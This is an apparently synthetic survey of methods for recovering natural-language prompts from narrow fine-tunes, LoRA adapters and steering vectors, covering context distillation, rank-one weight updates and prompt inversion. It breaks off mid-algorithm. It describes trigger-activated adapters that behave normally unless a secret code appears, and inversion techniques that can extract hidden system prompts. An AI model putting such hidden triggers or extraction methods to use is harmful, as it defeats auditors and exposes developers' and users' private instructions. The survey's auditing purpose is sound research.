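# Translating Narrow Fine-Tunes and Steering Vectors Back into Natural-Language Prompts

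## What it means to turn a modification back into a prompt

Turning a modification back into a prompt means taking a language model that someone has altered, either by training it further or by intervening directly in its internal computation, and finding text that accounts for the alteration. The text might describe what changed, make the unaltered model behave like the altered one when added to a user's question, or do both.

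Such a text is useful because people can read it. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reviewer can check a document, edit one line of it and hand it to a different model, whereas the same behaviour stored as weights is a block of numbers that works with only one model. The training data could partly substitute for the text, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often do not publish this data and that it can be too large to work through.

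### Prompts, weights and activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. A chatbot's user writes part of the text, and the developer usually writes another part, the system prompt, which comes before the conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's system prompt supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. Willison (2026) notes in the blog post *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, but not for its coding tool.

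A model's output probabilities depend on the input text and on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, and a narrow fine-tune uses a small dataset with a single purpose. The model then shows the new behaviour without any instructions in the prompt, leaving only the weight diff to inspect, which is the new weights minus the old ones.

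LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. It leaves an original weight matrix W untouched and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. A square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. For a rank-4 correction to that matrix, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 entries. Hu and colleagues corrected only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Such a file, called a LoRA adapter, is no easier to read than the model itself.

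Steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers at each token position, the activation, and the next layer works from it. Steering replaces an activation h with

h + λv,

where v is a fixed steering vector and λ sets its strength. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, built one for "answer in German" by a common recipe: run German texts and their English counterparts through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract the English average from the German one. A positive λ pushes the model towards German and a negative one pushes it away.

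Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026, *From Weights to Activations*). Their effects overlap, since a prompt also alters the activations at every later token. But Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that prompts act strongly on some tokens and barely on others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce. Context distillation is an established way to go from text to weights, training a model to answer without a prompt as it answered with one, but going from weights back to text is harder.

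### The problem stated

Let M be the base model, meaning the model before the modification under study. It may already be a finished chatbot. Let M' be the modified model, whether the modification is a weight update or a steering vector. Write M'(y | x) for the probability that M' gives the answer y to the input x, and M(y | p, x) for the probability that the base model gives that answer when a text p accompanies the input. The problem is to find p such that

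M(y | p, x) ≈ M'(y | x)

for all inputs x in a stated range. A text that achieves this is an equivalent prompt.

The formula leaves two things open. The first is what counts as text. A soft prompt, which is a sequence of trained vectors fed to the model in place of the embeddings that normally represent tokens, can satisfy the formula even though a person can't read it. Here p must consist of tokens from the model's vocabulary, but those tokens don't yet have to make sense.

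Whether a prompt is equivalent to a modification also depends on the range of inputs. Goel and colleagues trained adapters that make a model bring up some topic, such as the NBA, only when the user's message opens with a code starting with 432. On all other messages, the model answers like an ordinary assistant. If the inputs leave out the code, an empty prompt therefore reproduces the modified model's behavior almost perfectly, and an auditor who tested only everyday questions would conclude that there was nothing to translate.

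### Three standards a text can meet

The most demanding standard is state equivalence, which requires the prompted base model to have the same activations as the modified model. For a steered model, a match through the final layer also guarantees the same output, because the model computes its probabilities from that layer's activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that under practical assumptions a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. Prompts are countable, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous space, and adding the steering vector v to one of those points will almost never give exactly another. The theorem does not limit how close a prompt's activations can come to the steered ones.

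Behavioural equivalence requires only that the output probabilities nearly agree, so the internal processing can differ. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compares natural prompts, layer by layer, with machine-optimised strings that have similar effects. In instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, the internal representations of the two kinds of prompt are similar at first, diverge in the middle layers and converge again only in the last few. Conversely, Akar warns that a text can come close to the target activations and still fail to produce the behaviour that the steering vector produces.

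Different prompts can also produce the same behaviour as a modification. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) studies predictors of binary sequences, a setting small enough for the researchers to score every possible prompt up to a given length. Many prompts around the best one did almost equally well. A prompt that works is therefore not necessarily the instruction the developer started from, and an ordinary narrow fine-tune may never have had one.

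The remaining standard is correct description, meaning that the text is true of the difference between M and M'. Goel and colleagues turn this into the task of correctly answering, in words, a question about how M and M' differ, given both models. No model has to receive the answer as a prompt, but the answer has to be checked against a known truth, which is usually missing for a model found in the wild. Goel and colleagues therefore choose the answer first and then train a model to fit it.

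A correct description of a fine-tuned behaviour can fail to produce that behaviour when used as a prompt. Swadha and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a household game in which a model types commands to find, clean or heat objects. They trained two adapters for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each on expert games with one pointless habit added. With one adapter, the model checks its inventory just before the winning move; with the other, it types "look" after first picking something up. The adapted models kept to their habits in 87% and 85% of test games, and the base model never showed either. When the researchers gave the base model a text stating the rule outright, it complied in 3% of games for the inventory rule and 19% for the other. The size of the shortfall depends on the rule. When the researchers searched for habits that the model would adopt from text, they found two that it followed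 in 65% and 53% of games.

The opposite failure is a text that causes a behaviour without describing it. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 outputs for each of a set of ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts that made the same outputs likely. One original was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Shown the outputs, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which omits the request for two ways. An automatic search over tokens produced "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and the model's answers to this string were much closer to its answers to the original than its answers to GPT-4's guess were. Over 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess found a closer match than the guess about 92% of the time. Few readers would work out the instruction from these strings, although parts of them are meaningful (*két* is Hungarian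 for "two").

Akar got a similar result using the German steering vector as the target instead of another prompt. For each of 30 English prompts, a search built a 20-token suffix, starting from a row of x's. With these suffixes, Gemma-2-2B answered in German in 87% of cases, compared with 90% when the steering vector itself was applied at the same positions. On three other small models, the suffixes reached 97% to 100%. Suffixes of this kind are typically unreadable. The test checked only the language of the answers, not whether the suffix and the vector gave them nearly the same probabilities, so it shows that unreadable text can reproduce a steering vector's main effect but not that the two are fully equivalent in behaviour.

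### Measuring how well a text does

The usual measure of behavioural equivalence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a single input x it is

KL = Σ_y M'(y | x) · ln [ M'(y | x) / M(y | p, x) ],

a sum over all possible answers y, which researchers then average over the inputs. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Because each term carries the weight M'(y | x), the total grows fastest where the modified model often gives an answer that the prompted base model almost never gives.

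There are too many possible paragraph-length answers to sum over, so Melamed and colleagues estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the reference distribution, computing each answer's log-probability under both conditions, and averaging the difference. In their soil example, GPT-4's guess had a divergence of 19.4 and the garbled string had 3.7. These figures are totals over all the tokens in an answer, so they are not comparable with figures for a one-word reply.

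Where a task has a score, a simpler measure is available, the share of the modification's gain that the text recovers. Swadha and colleagues define it as

R = (score with the text − base score) / (modified model's score − base score).

A value of 1 means the text improves the base model as much as the modification did, and a negative value means the text makes the base model worse. Because R compares averages, a text can score high by succeeding on quite different inputs from those the modified model succeeds on.

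To measure description instead, researchers can extract the key instructions from the document behind a modification, if there is one, into a fixed checklist and count how many the recovered text states. Swadha and colleagues have a separate model score each item, giving one point for an instruction stated in full, half a point for a partial statement, and nothing for one that is missing or contradicted. The average is the text's coverage. Because a long text could score well by including a lot, they also report the share of its content that the original does not support. Coverage measures how well the text was extracted if the adapter was trained to output the document itself (a recitation adapter), and how well it was inferred if the adapter was trained only on answers that the document shaped (a behavioural adapter).

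A reader, meaning any method or model that produces text about a weight diff or an activation it is given, can score well on any of these measures by writing plausible general advice that would suit many modifications. The wrong-adapter control tests for this by running the same reader on an unrelated adapter. One of the readers that Swadha and colleagues built converts an adapter's weights into a soft prompt for a writing model. Its documents stated 22.7% of the original instructions with the right adapter and 22.5% with the wrong one. The near-identical scores show that the text was confabulation, fluent writing with no support in what the reader was given, though 22.7% alone would have looked like partial success.

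### A worked example

Suppose the model can answer only yes or no, and its inputs come in two types, A and B, in equal numbers. The modification has made the model much more likely to say yes on type A and has not changed its behavior on type B. Someone then finds a text p that seems to reproduce the change.

| | Type A | Type B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified model, probability of yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
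| Base model, probability of yes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Prompted base model, probability of yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| KL from modified to base model (nats) | 1.146 | 0 | 0.573 |
| KL from modified to prompted base model (nats) | 0.037 | 0.087 | 0.062 |

The first KL entry is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.146, and the others are calculated the same way. The average divergence falls from about 0.57 nats to 0.06, so the prompt closes about 89% of the gap. But on type B, where the modification had no effect, the prompt raises the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.7. This side effect accounts for more than two thirds of the remaining divergence, which the average doesn't show.

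R is more misleading. If the score is how often the model says yes, the prompt recovers (0.75 − 0.35) / (0.70 − 0.35), or about 114%, of the gain. This looks better than perfect, even though the prompt is off on both types of input.

The 89% also depends on the even split between A and B. If only one input in ten is type A, the same prompt closes about 28% of the gap. If type A makes up less than about 7% of inputs, the prompt moves the base model further from the modified model.

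## How prompts become weights and steering vectors

Researchers can turn a text into a weight update or a steering vector in several ways. Each method loses part of the text's effect, and nobody can recover that part from the resulting update or vector.

### Context distillation

Context distillation goes back to Askell and colleagues (2021) and Snell and colleagues (2022). It is the equivalent-prompt problem in reverse, with the prompt p known and the modified model M' unknown. The procedure has four steps:

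1. Choose the prompt p and collect inputs x of the kind the model will meet in use.
2. Run the base model on p together with each x. Keep the answer and, at every token of it, the probabilities for the next token.
3. Give a second copy of the model the input without p, followed by the same answer, and compute its probabilities at the same positions.
4. Adjust the copy's weights, or a LoRA adapter attached to it, to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Repeat over many inputs.

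A version that needs less compute fine-tunes the copy on the prompted model's answers and ignores the probabilities. In both versions, the copy is trained only on how p changes the answers to the chosen inputs, without being given the text of p. If p contains a rule about refunds and none of the inputs involves a refund, the rule may not affect the training data.

Distillation can preserve a prompt's average performance quite well. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, with six tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the model got 89.3% of test items right. After distillation, it got 88.0% right with no examples.

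The match was looser on individual items. The models Skianis and Likas trained by gradient descent, including the distilled one, gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of items. Where the prompted model was wrong, they made the same mistake only 13% to 18% of the time, so the training reproduced the task more faithfully than the prompt's exact effect.

Long documents are harder to store in weights than short tasks. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) reports that a method that moved the whole context into the weights kept too little information once the text was removed. It attributes this to fine details making the training unstable. The paper promotes a competing method, which keeps the context as a small set of special tokens, so the comparison is not neutral.

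Distillation also needs a new training run for every prompt. A hypernetwork, a network trained to output a modification for another model, needs heavy training only once and then converts each new text in a single pass. The hypernetwork HyperSteer takes a user's prompt and a steering instruction and outputs a change to the activations. The AxBench benchmark tests how well a model works each of 500 concepts into its answers, with a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, fluency and relevance. Heyman and Vandeputte list HyperSteer's scores as 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B, slightly above ordinary prompting at 0.731 and 1.075.

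### A context as a rank-one update

For a single token, an exact formula gives the weight update that replaces a context. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention lets a token collect information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. A context can therefore affect a later token only through attention. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to move the context's effect into the MLP's weights.

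Let x be the current token and C the context before it. Write A(x) for the attention output without the context and A(C, x) for the output with it. In a simplified layer, the MLP multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W and passes the result to further operations f. The update ΔW should make the layer compute the same thing without the context as W computes with it:

f((W + ΔW) A(x)) = f(W A(C, x)).

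This holds if the inputs to f are equal, which means that

ΔW A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x)).

The equation fixes what ΔW does to one vector, A(x), and nothing else, so infinitely many matrices satisfy it. Dherin and colleagues pick the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. That matrix has no effect on any vector perpendicular to A(x), and its formula is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

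Multiplying both sides by A(x) confirms this because A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², which cancels the denominator. The matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is one.

As a two-dimensional example of the formula, let W be the identity matrix, A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 2). The context shifts the attention output by (0, 2), and ‖A(x)‖² is 1. The update is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 0), which is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Adding it to W gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), which maps (1, 0) to (1, 2), the same output that W gives with the context.

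A second token has attention output (0, 1), which the same context turns into (1, 1). The patched matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged because it is perpendicular to the first token's attention output. The second token therefore needs its own update, the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 1), which gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

In real transformers, a skip connection also carries the attention output around the MLP. Dherin and colleagues handle this by adding a vector to the layer's output as well as changing the matrix, and they note that this vector resembles a steering vector. They tested the full version on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The layer outputs with the context matched those with patched weights and no context to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the derivation and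 again finds a rank-one update.

The result is exact, but it doesn't produce a reusable adapter. The model would need a new ΔW for each token, and computing each ΔW requires running the model with the context present to get A(C, x). Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single update represents a context exactly.

### Pooling the updates into one

The two updates in the example can still be combined by adding them. The sum, with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), gives the right result for both tokens because their attention outputs are linearly independent. It usually fails for a third token. Suppose that token's attention output is (1, 1) and the context turns it into (2, 0). The combined update would produce (2, 3), and no single update works for all three tokens.

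Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, settle for the best compromise. Write aᵢ for the attention output of token i without the instruction and δᵢ for the shift that the instruction causes. They choose the single matrix Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Δaᵢ − Wδᵢ‖².

The solution is Δ = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ) Z⁻¹, where Z = Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ. For the three tokens above, Δ has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1).

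| Attention output without context | With context | Shift | Result with the pooled matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |

The pooled matrix gets the first coordinate right for every token but is off by 1 on the second, so its total squared error is 3. The error would be 7 with no update and about 5.3 if the average shift, (2/3, 1/3), were added to every token.

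For each layer, Mazzawi and colleagues run the original model with the instruction and the patched model without it on the same examples, and record how the attention outputs differ. They average the differences to get a vector correction and solve a least-squares problem to get a matrix correction. They then scale both corrections by a step size and apply them before moving to the next layer.

In tests on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, how well this worked depended on the instruction. With patches made from ten examples in place of the instruction, the model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, the same as with the instruction. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 92.7% for translating French words, and from 79.0% to 47.6% for naming a country's capital or the country a capital belongs to. A patch for rewriting toxic sentences cut toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, about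 as low as the prompt did, but its rewrites were less similar to the reference versions than the prompt's were (62.2 against 68.1 on a similarity score).

The researchers also stored invented dictionaries in the weights and asked the model for the entries, first with the question wordings they had used to compute the patch and then with new ones.

| Entries in the dictionary | Accuracy, same wordings | Accuracy, new wordings |
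|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

With the dictionary in the prompt, the model had answered the original wordings perfectly at every size. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, in which the least-squares fit adapted to the form of the questions as well as to the dictionary's content. A patch like this reflects both the text and the examples used to convert it.

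Skianis and Likas found the same weakness in an update made by ordinary training. Their trained rank-one update to a single matrix scored 88.2% on the original test format but 48% when they rephrased the items as questions and answers. The prompted model still scored 89% on the rephrased items. They also tried a fixed rank-one update computed in the style of Dherin and colleagues, which scored only 12.8% on the original format. Since the trained update had the same rank, the low score came from how they computed the matrix, not its rank. They did not test the pooling method of Mazzawi and colleagues.

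*PatchKV* (2026) applies the pooling idea to long documents, computing one patch per MLP from a set of reference questions. It uses the patches alongside a compressed copy of the model's stored attention data, so the patches only have to make up for what the compression loses.

### Steering vectors from contrasting prompts

Most steering vectors also begin as text. An early method, *activation addition*, runs a model on two prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Its developers describe the vector as "implicitly specified through normal prompts". Contrastive activation addition, which Akar adapted for the German vector, averages the difference over many pairs of prompts. Representation engineering takes the direction along which the differences vary most.

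What the vector encodes depends on the choice of prompt pairs. If the two sets of prompts differ only in the intended concept, subtraction cancels everything else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the sets often also differ in length, syntax, answer format or task framing, and that the vector may then encode these differences too. Someone who later describes such a vector may correctly report a feature that its maker never intended.

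Even with perfect pairs, a constant vector keeps only the average shift and discards how the shift varies from token to token. Mazzawi and colleagues showed that this average is the best least-squares choice when one vector must be used for every token, which explains why averaging works as well as it does.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) worked out how much of this variation matters in the smallest case, where a shift to one existing token replaces one added prompt token in one attention head. The head outputs a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the token being processed. To replace the added token, the shifted token must receive the combined weight of both tokens and contribute the weighted average of their vectors. Zhu and Zhu proved that a shift can do this exactly if the head's matrices meet a certain condition.

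A shift built for one later token is exact for only a restricted family of other tokens, because the weights change with the token being processed. Outside that family, Zhu and Zhu's bound on the error grows in proportion to the distance from it. Longer prompts can shrink the family, and in their experiments the match between steering and prompting generally got worse as they added prompt tokens or steered more positions. The proofs hold the surrounding activations fixed and cover only one layer, so they don't establish that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

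Weight updates can become steering vectors too. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) scale a LoRA adapter by a strength s and calculate how fast each activation changes as s rises from zero. This rate depends on the input, so they average it over a sample of inputs and use the average as the steering vector. They report better control than with existing steering methods. The approximation gets worse when the activations' response to s is strongly nonlinear or differs between inputs. The resulting vector may not originate from a prompt.

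### Letting the strength vary by position

To measure a prompt's effect on each token, Heyman and Vandeputte had a model answer with an instruction in its prompt, then fed it the same answer without the instruction and took the difference in activations. These shifts match a constant steering vector only if they all have the same direction and length, and their lengths clearly differ. When the instruction asked for sycophancy, the shifts were largest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either sycophantic or neutral.

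Their replacement keeps a single direction z but calculates a separate strength for each token. In each steered layer, an activation h becomes

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z,

where α sets the overall strength and training finds w, b and z. The training data consist of answers in which the prompt had worked. One version of the training makes the steered activations match the prompted ones, and another makes the prompted answers likely without regard to the activations inside.

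The table gives their results for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). All the trained methods used activation matching. A judge model scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, and the researchers adjusted α until the answers were as coherent as the prompted model's.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
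| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Position-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Position-specific strengths, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helps considerably when steering only one layer. When steering every layer, the advantage nearly disappears, and constant vectors do better on one model. The activations suggest a reason. A constant vector applied at one layer moves that layer further from its prompted state than no steering would, but later layers partly correct the error.

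On AxBench, steering with position-specific strengths in all layers scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, higher than prompting on both models. The average-difference vector scored 0.178 and 0.322, respectively.

Formatting instructions were harder to imitate. Four models followed them 11% to 19% of the time with a trained constant vector in one layer, 55% to 66% with a vector in one layer whose strength varied by position, and 62% to 86% with the prompt itself. For these instructions, training on the answers usually worked better than training to match activations, and for several types of instruction the activation match barely improved. Some instructions contain a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single direction cannot specify. The method replaces single instructions rather than full system prompts.

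### Why the reverse problem is ill-posed

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Recovering a prompt from a weight update or a steering vector can fail all three conditions.

Different prompts can lead to the same update. In context distillation, two prompts that give the same probabilities on every training input produce identical training data, and therefore identical weights if the rest of the training is the same. Mazzawi and colleagues made their multiplication patch using only sets of three single-digit numbers. The correct answers fit both "multiply the numbers" and "multiply three numbers, but add longer lists".

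Sometimes there is no single original prompt to recover. Heyman and Vandeputte pooled results from five wordings of the instruction for each trait, so their trained vectors don't correspond to any one wording. Yet the choice of wording still affects the model's activations. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, from the tenth layer on, activations under two equivalent instructions differed more from each other than the prompted activations differed from their best imitation.

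One text can also lead to very different updates. Skianis and Likas gave frontier models a small model's weights and 16 solved examples, and let them edit the weights with code but without gradient training. Claude Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 weights, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed about 4.4 million. In the runs that Fable and Opus finished, their edited models scored 88.5% and 90.4%, respectively. Dherin and colleagues consider a narrower problem, finding every matrix that reproduces one context's output for one token, and call even that ill-posed.

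An arbitrary update may correspond to no text at all. A context C that accounts for ΔW has to satisfy

ΔW A(x) = W (A(C, x) − A(x))

for every token x, and the same text has to satisfy the corresponding equations in every other layer. Attention heads output weighted averages, so in a model that keeps its activations within a fixed range, a context can shift the attention output only so far. Nothing limits the size of ΔW in the same way. Multiply an update by a thousand and the equation will usually demand a shift that no context can cause. For steering vectors, the theorem of Mishra and colleagues rules out an exact match even at ordinary sizes.

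The best-fitting prompt can also be unstable, because weights change continuously while text changes in whole tokens. If several prompts fit an update almost equally well, a little more training or a few different examples can change which one fits best.

These equations require the same internal states, but an equivalent prompt only has to produce the same behaviour, so a useful approximate prompt may exist even when an exact solution does not. When several texts fit about equally well, a method needs another criterion, such as fluency, to choose among them, and that criterion can add details that the update doesn't support.

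## Recovering a prompt from outputs or activations

The reverse problem is easier when a real prompt produced the behaviour, because at least one solution then exists. Prompt inversion is the task of recovering such a prompt from the model's next-token probabilities, the text it wrote, or its activations. Most of the research treats this as a security problem, because an outsider might extract a chatbot's secret system prompt or a user's private message.

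### From next-token probabilities

Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced this problem for language models in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). To test how long a word leaves a trace in the model's next-token probabilities, they first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the probabilities at later positions. The KL divergence between the two versions shrank with distance from the changed word, but the stored probabilities still differed. Much of the difference was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which barely affect KL divergence.

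Morris and colleagues' inverter takes a single vector as input, the model's probabilities for the first token after the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, this vector has 32,000 entries. They take the logarithms, cut the vector into 42 pieces and pass each piece through a small network. The 42 results go into T5, a text model with 222 million parameters, in place of word embeddings. They trained T5 to write out the prompt, using about 2.3 million prompts, each paired with its probability vector.

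On prompts held out from training, the inverter recovered 27% word for word from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. Token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of original tokens recovered, was 78 and 76 out of 100, respectively. The errors often kept a prompt's structure but got its specifics wrong. For example, a question about whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year of *Of Mice and Men* came back as one about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with nothing in the recovered text to suggest a mistake.

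A single vector of next-token probabilities misses parts of the prompt that affect the answer only later, so Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities at many steps of the answer. They also compressed the data. A model computes its scores by multiplying one final activation by a fixed matrix, so the scores for the whole vocabulary contain no more information than that activation. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 numbers can replace all 100,277 scores.

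The PILS method recovered 51% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On Llama 3 Instruct, a version that used fewer steps recovered 33%. System prompts were much harder to recover. Token F1 fell from 89 on ordinary instructions to 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, and further training on 50 examples from each collection raised it only to 51 and 44. The system-prompt scores are more relevant to narrow fine-tunes, because a narrow fine-tune, like a system prompt, acts on many different inputs.

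Inverters that read probabilities also work poorly on models other than the one they were trained on. When Morris and colleagues moved an inverter from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat to the 13-billion version, token F1 fell from 76 to 44. PILS scored 38 on Mistral 7B Instruct, where Output2Prompt, an inverter that reads only text, scored 61. An inverter trained on a base model and applied to a modified one would face the same kind of mismatch. The loss might be smaller, since a narrow fine-tune is much closer to its base model than these models are to each other, but neither experiment measured this.

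If the model's weights are available, a search can replace the trained inverter. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called SODA. It fills each position of a fixed-length prompt with an even blend of all tokens, runs the blend through the model and compares the resulting scores with the recorded ones. It then shifts the blend towards tokens that reduce the difference, and restarts if it gets stuck. On random strings of one to ten tokens and a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly from the scores for one output token. A trained inverter recovered 3.9%, though random strings put it at a disadvantage because its base model, T5, was trained on natural text. SODA's success rate fell from 100% at three tokens to 14% at ten, and it needs the prompt's length as an input.

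Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA could use. The table shows the share of random inputs shorter than four tokens that SODA recovered exactly.

| Scores available per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the text | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| The highest | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| The ten highest | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
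| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

### From text alone

Output text contains only the token chosen at each step, so many prompts can fit the same answer. For example, "50" could answer either a question about the number of US states or the calculation 100 − 50 (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*).

The inverter is a T5 model trained in two stages. It first learns to predict prompts from answers, using pairs of prompts and GPT-4 answers. Reinforcement learning then gives it a positive reward if the recovered prompt's BLEU score against the true prompt is above 0.5, and a negative reward otherwise. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

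The finished inverter scored 0.59 on a set of general instructions and 0.63 on a set of factual questions. Output2Prompt scored 0.26 and 0.38, and GPT-4o mini, simply asked to guess the prompt, scored 0.38 and 0.45. Most of the gain came from the first stage, which alone reached 0.59 on both sets. Even recovered prompts that were close to the original could change the task, as when a request to make a sentence more effective came back as a request to make it more concise.

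Ye and colleagues deliberately did not reward the recovered prompt for reproducing the answer, because their assumed attacker wants the private information in the prompt, and one prompt can produce very different answers. For a modified model, however, reproducing the behaviour is the goal.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, do run the recovered prompts. PTP stands for previous-token prediction, and the method trains a language model to write backwards:

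1. Start the target model from each token in its vocabulary and let it continue for up to 256 tokens.
2. Reverse the order of the tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reversed texts, so that it learns to predict the token that came before.
4. Train it further on a few hundred real prompts with the target's answers, also reversed.
5. Give it a new answer in reverse. It continues with the prompt, last token first.

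The researchers tested PTP on 100 prompts to the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. PTP's token F1 was 64, compared with 21 for Output2Prompt trained on more prompts. They also report an "exact match" score of 65, but this can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those would have a token F1 of 100 and the average would then be at least 65. Output2Prompt scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning, 89 to 86. When the answers came from Llama 2 7B Chat, PTP's token F1 dropped to 12.

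Suhail and colleagues then gave the recovered prompts to the target model and compared its new answers with the old ones. The answers to PTP's prompts scored 88 for similarity in meaning. Answers to prompts from a method in which a language model repeatedly revises its guesses also scored 88, even though those prompts shared almost no tokens with the originals (token F1 0.3). The margin of error for that method was wide, at about 9 points, but the result suggests that resemblance to the original prompt is a poor guide to whether a text has the same effect.

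### From activations

Activations can identify the prompt completely. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation at their last token. Write r(s; θ) for that activation, where s is the prompt and θ the model's weights. Suppose the weights start at random values from a continuous distribution and training then takes any finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size. With probability one,

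s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts that fit in the model's context window. The proof takes two prompts and studies the squared distance between their activations,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

Transformers are usually built from functions smooth enough to make h real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two activations differ, so h is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights almost surely avoid a collision. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a gradient step almost never collapses a region of weights that has volume into one that has none.

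The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the activations of different prompts are. To measure this, the researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on each of six models. They found no collisions, which they defined as pairs less than one millionth apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Collisions can still occur if someone builds them into a model, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

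Fine-tuning normally preserves this property, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) note in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. But the property concerns a fine-tuned model's activations on the prompts it is given. It doesn't imply that some prompt would produce the same activations in the base model.

### SipIt, token by token

To find the prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues devised an algorithm called SipIt. It needs the model's weights and the activation at every position of the prompt in one layer. Because an activation depends only on the current token and those before it, SipIt can recover the prompt from left to right:

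1. For the first position, run the model on one candidate token after another and compare each activation with the recorded one.
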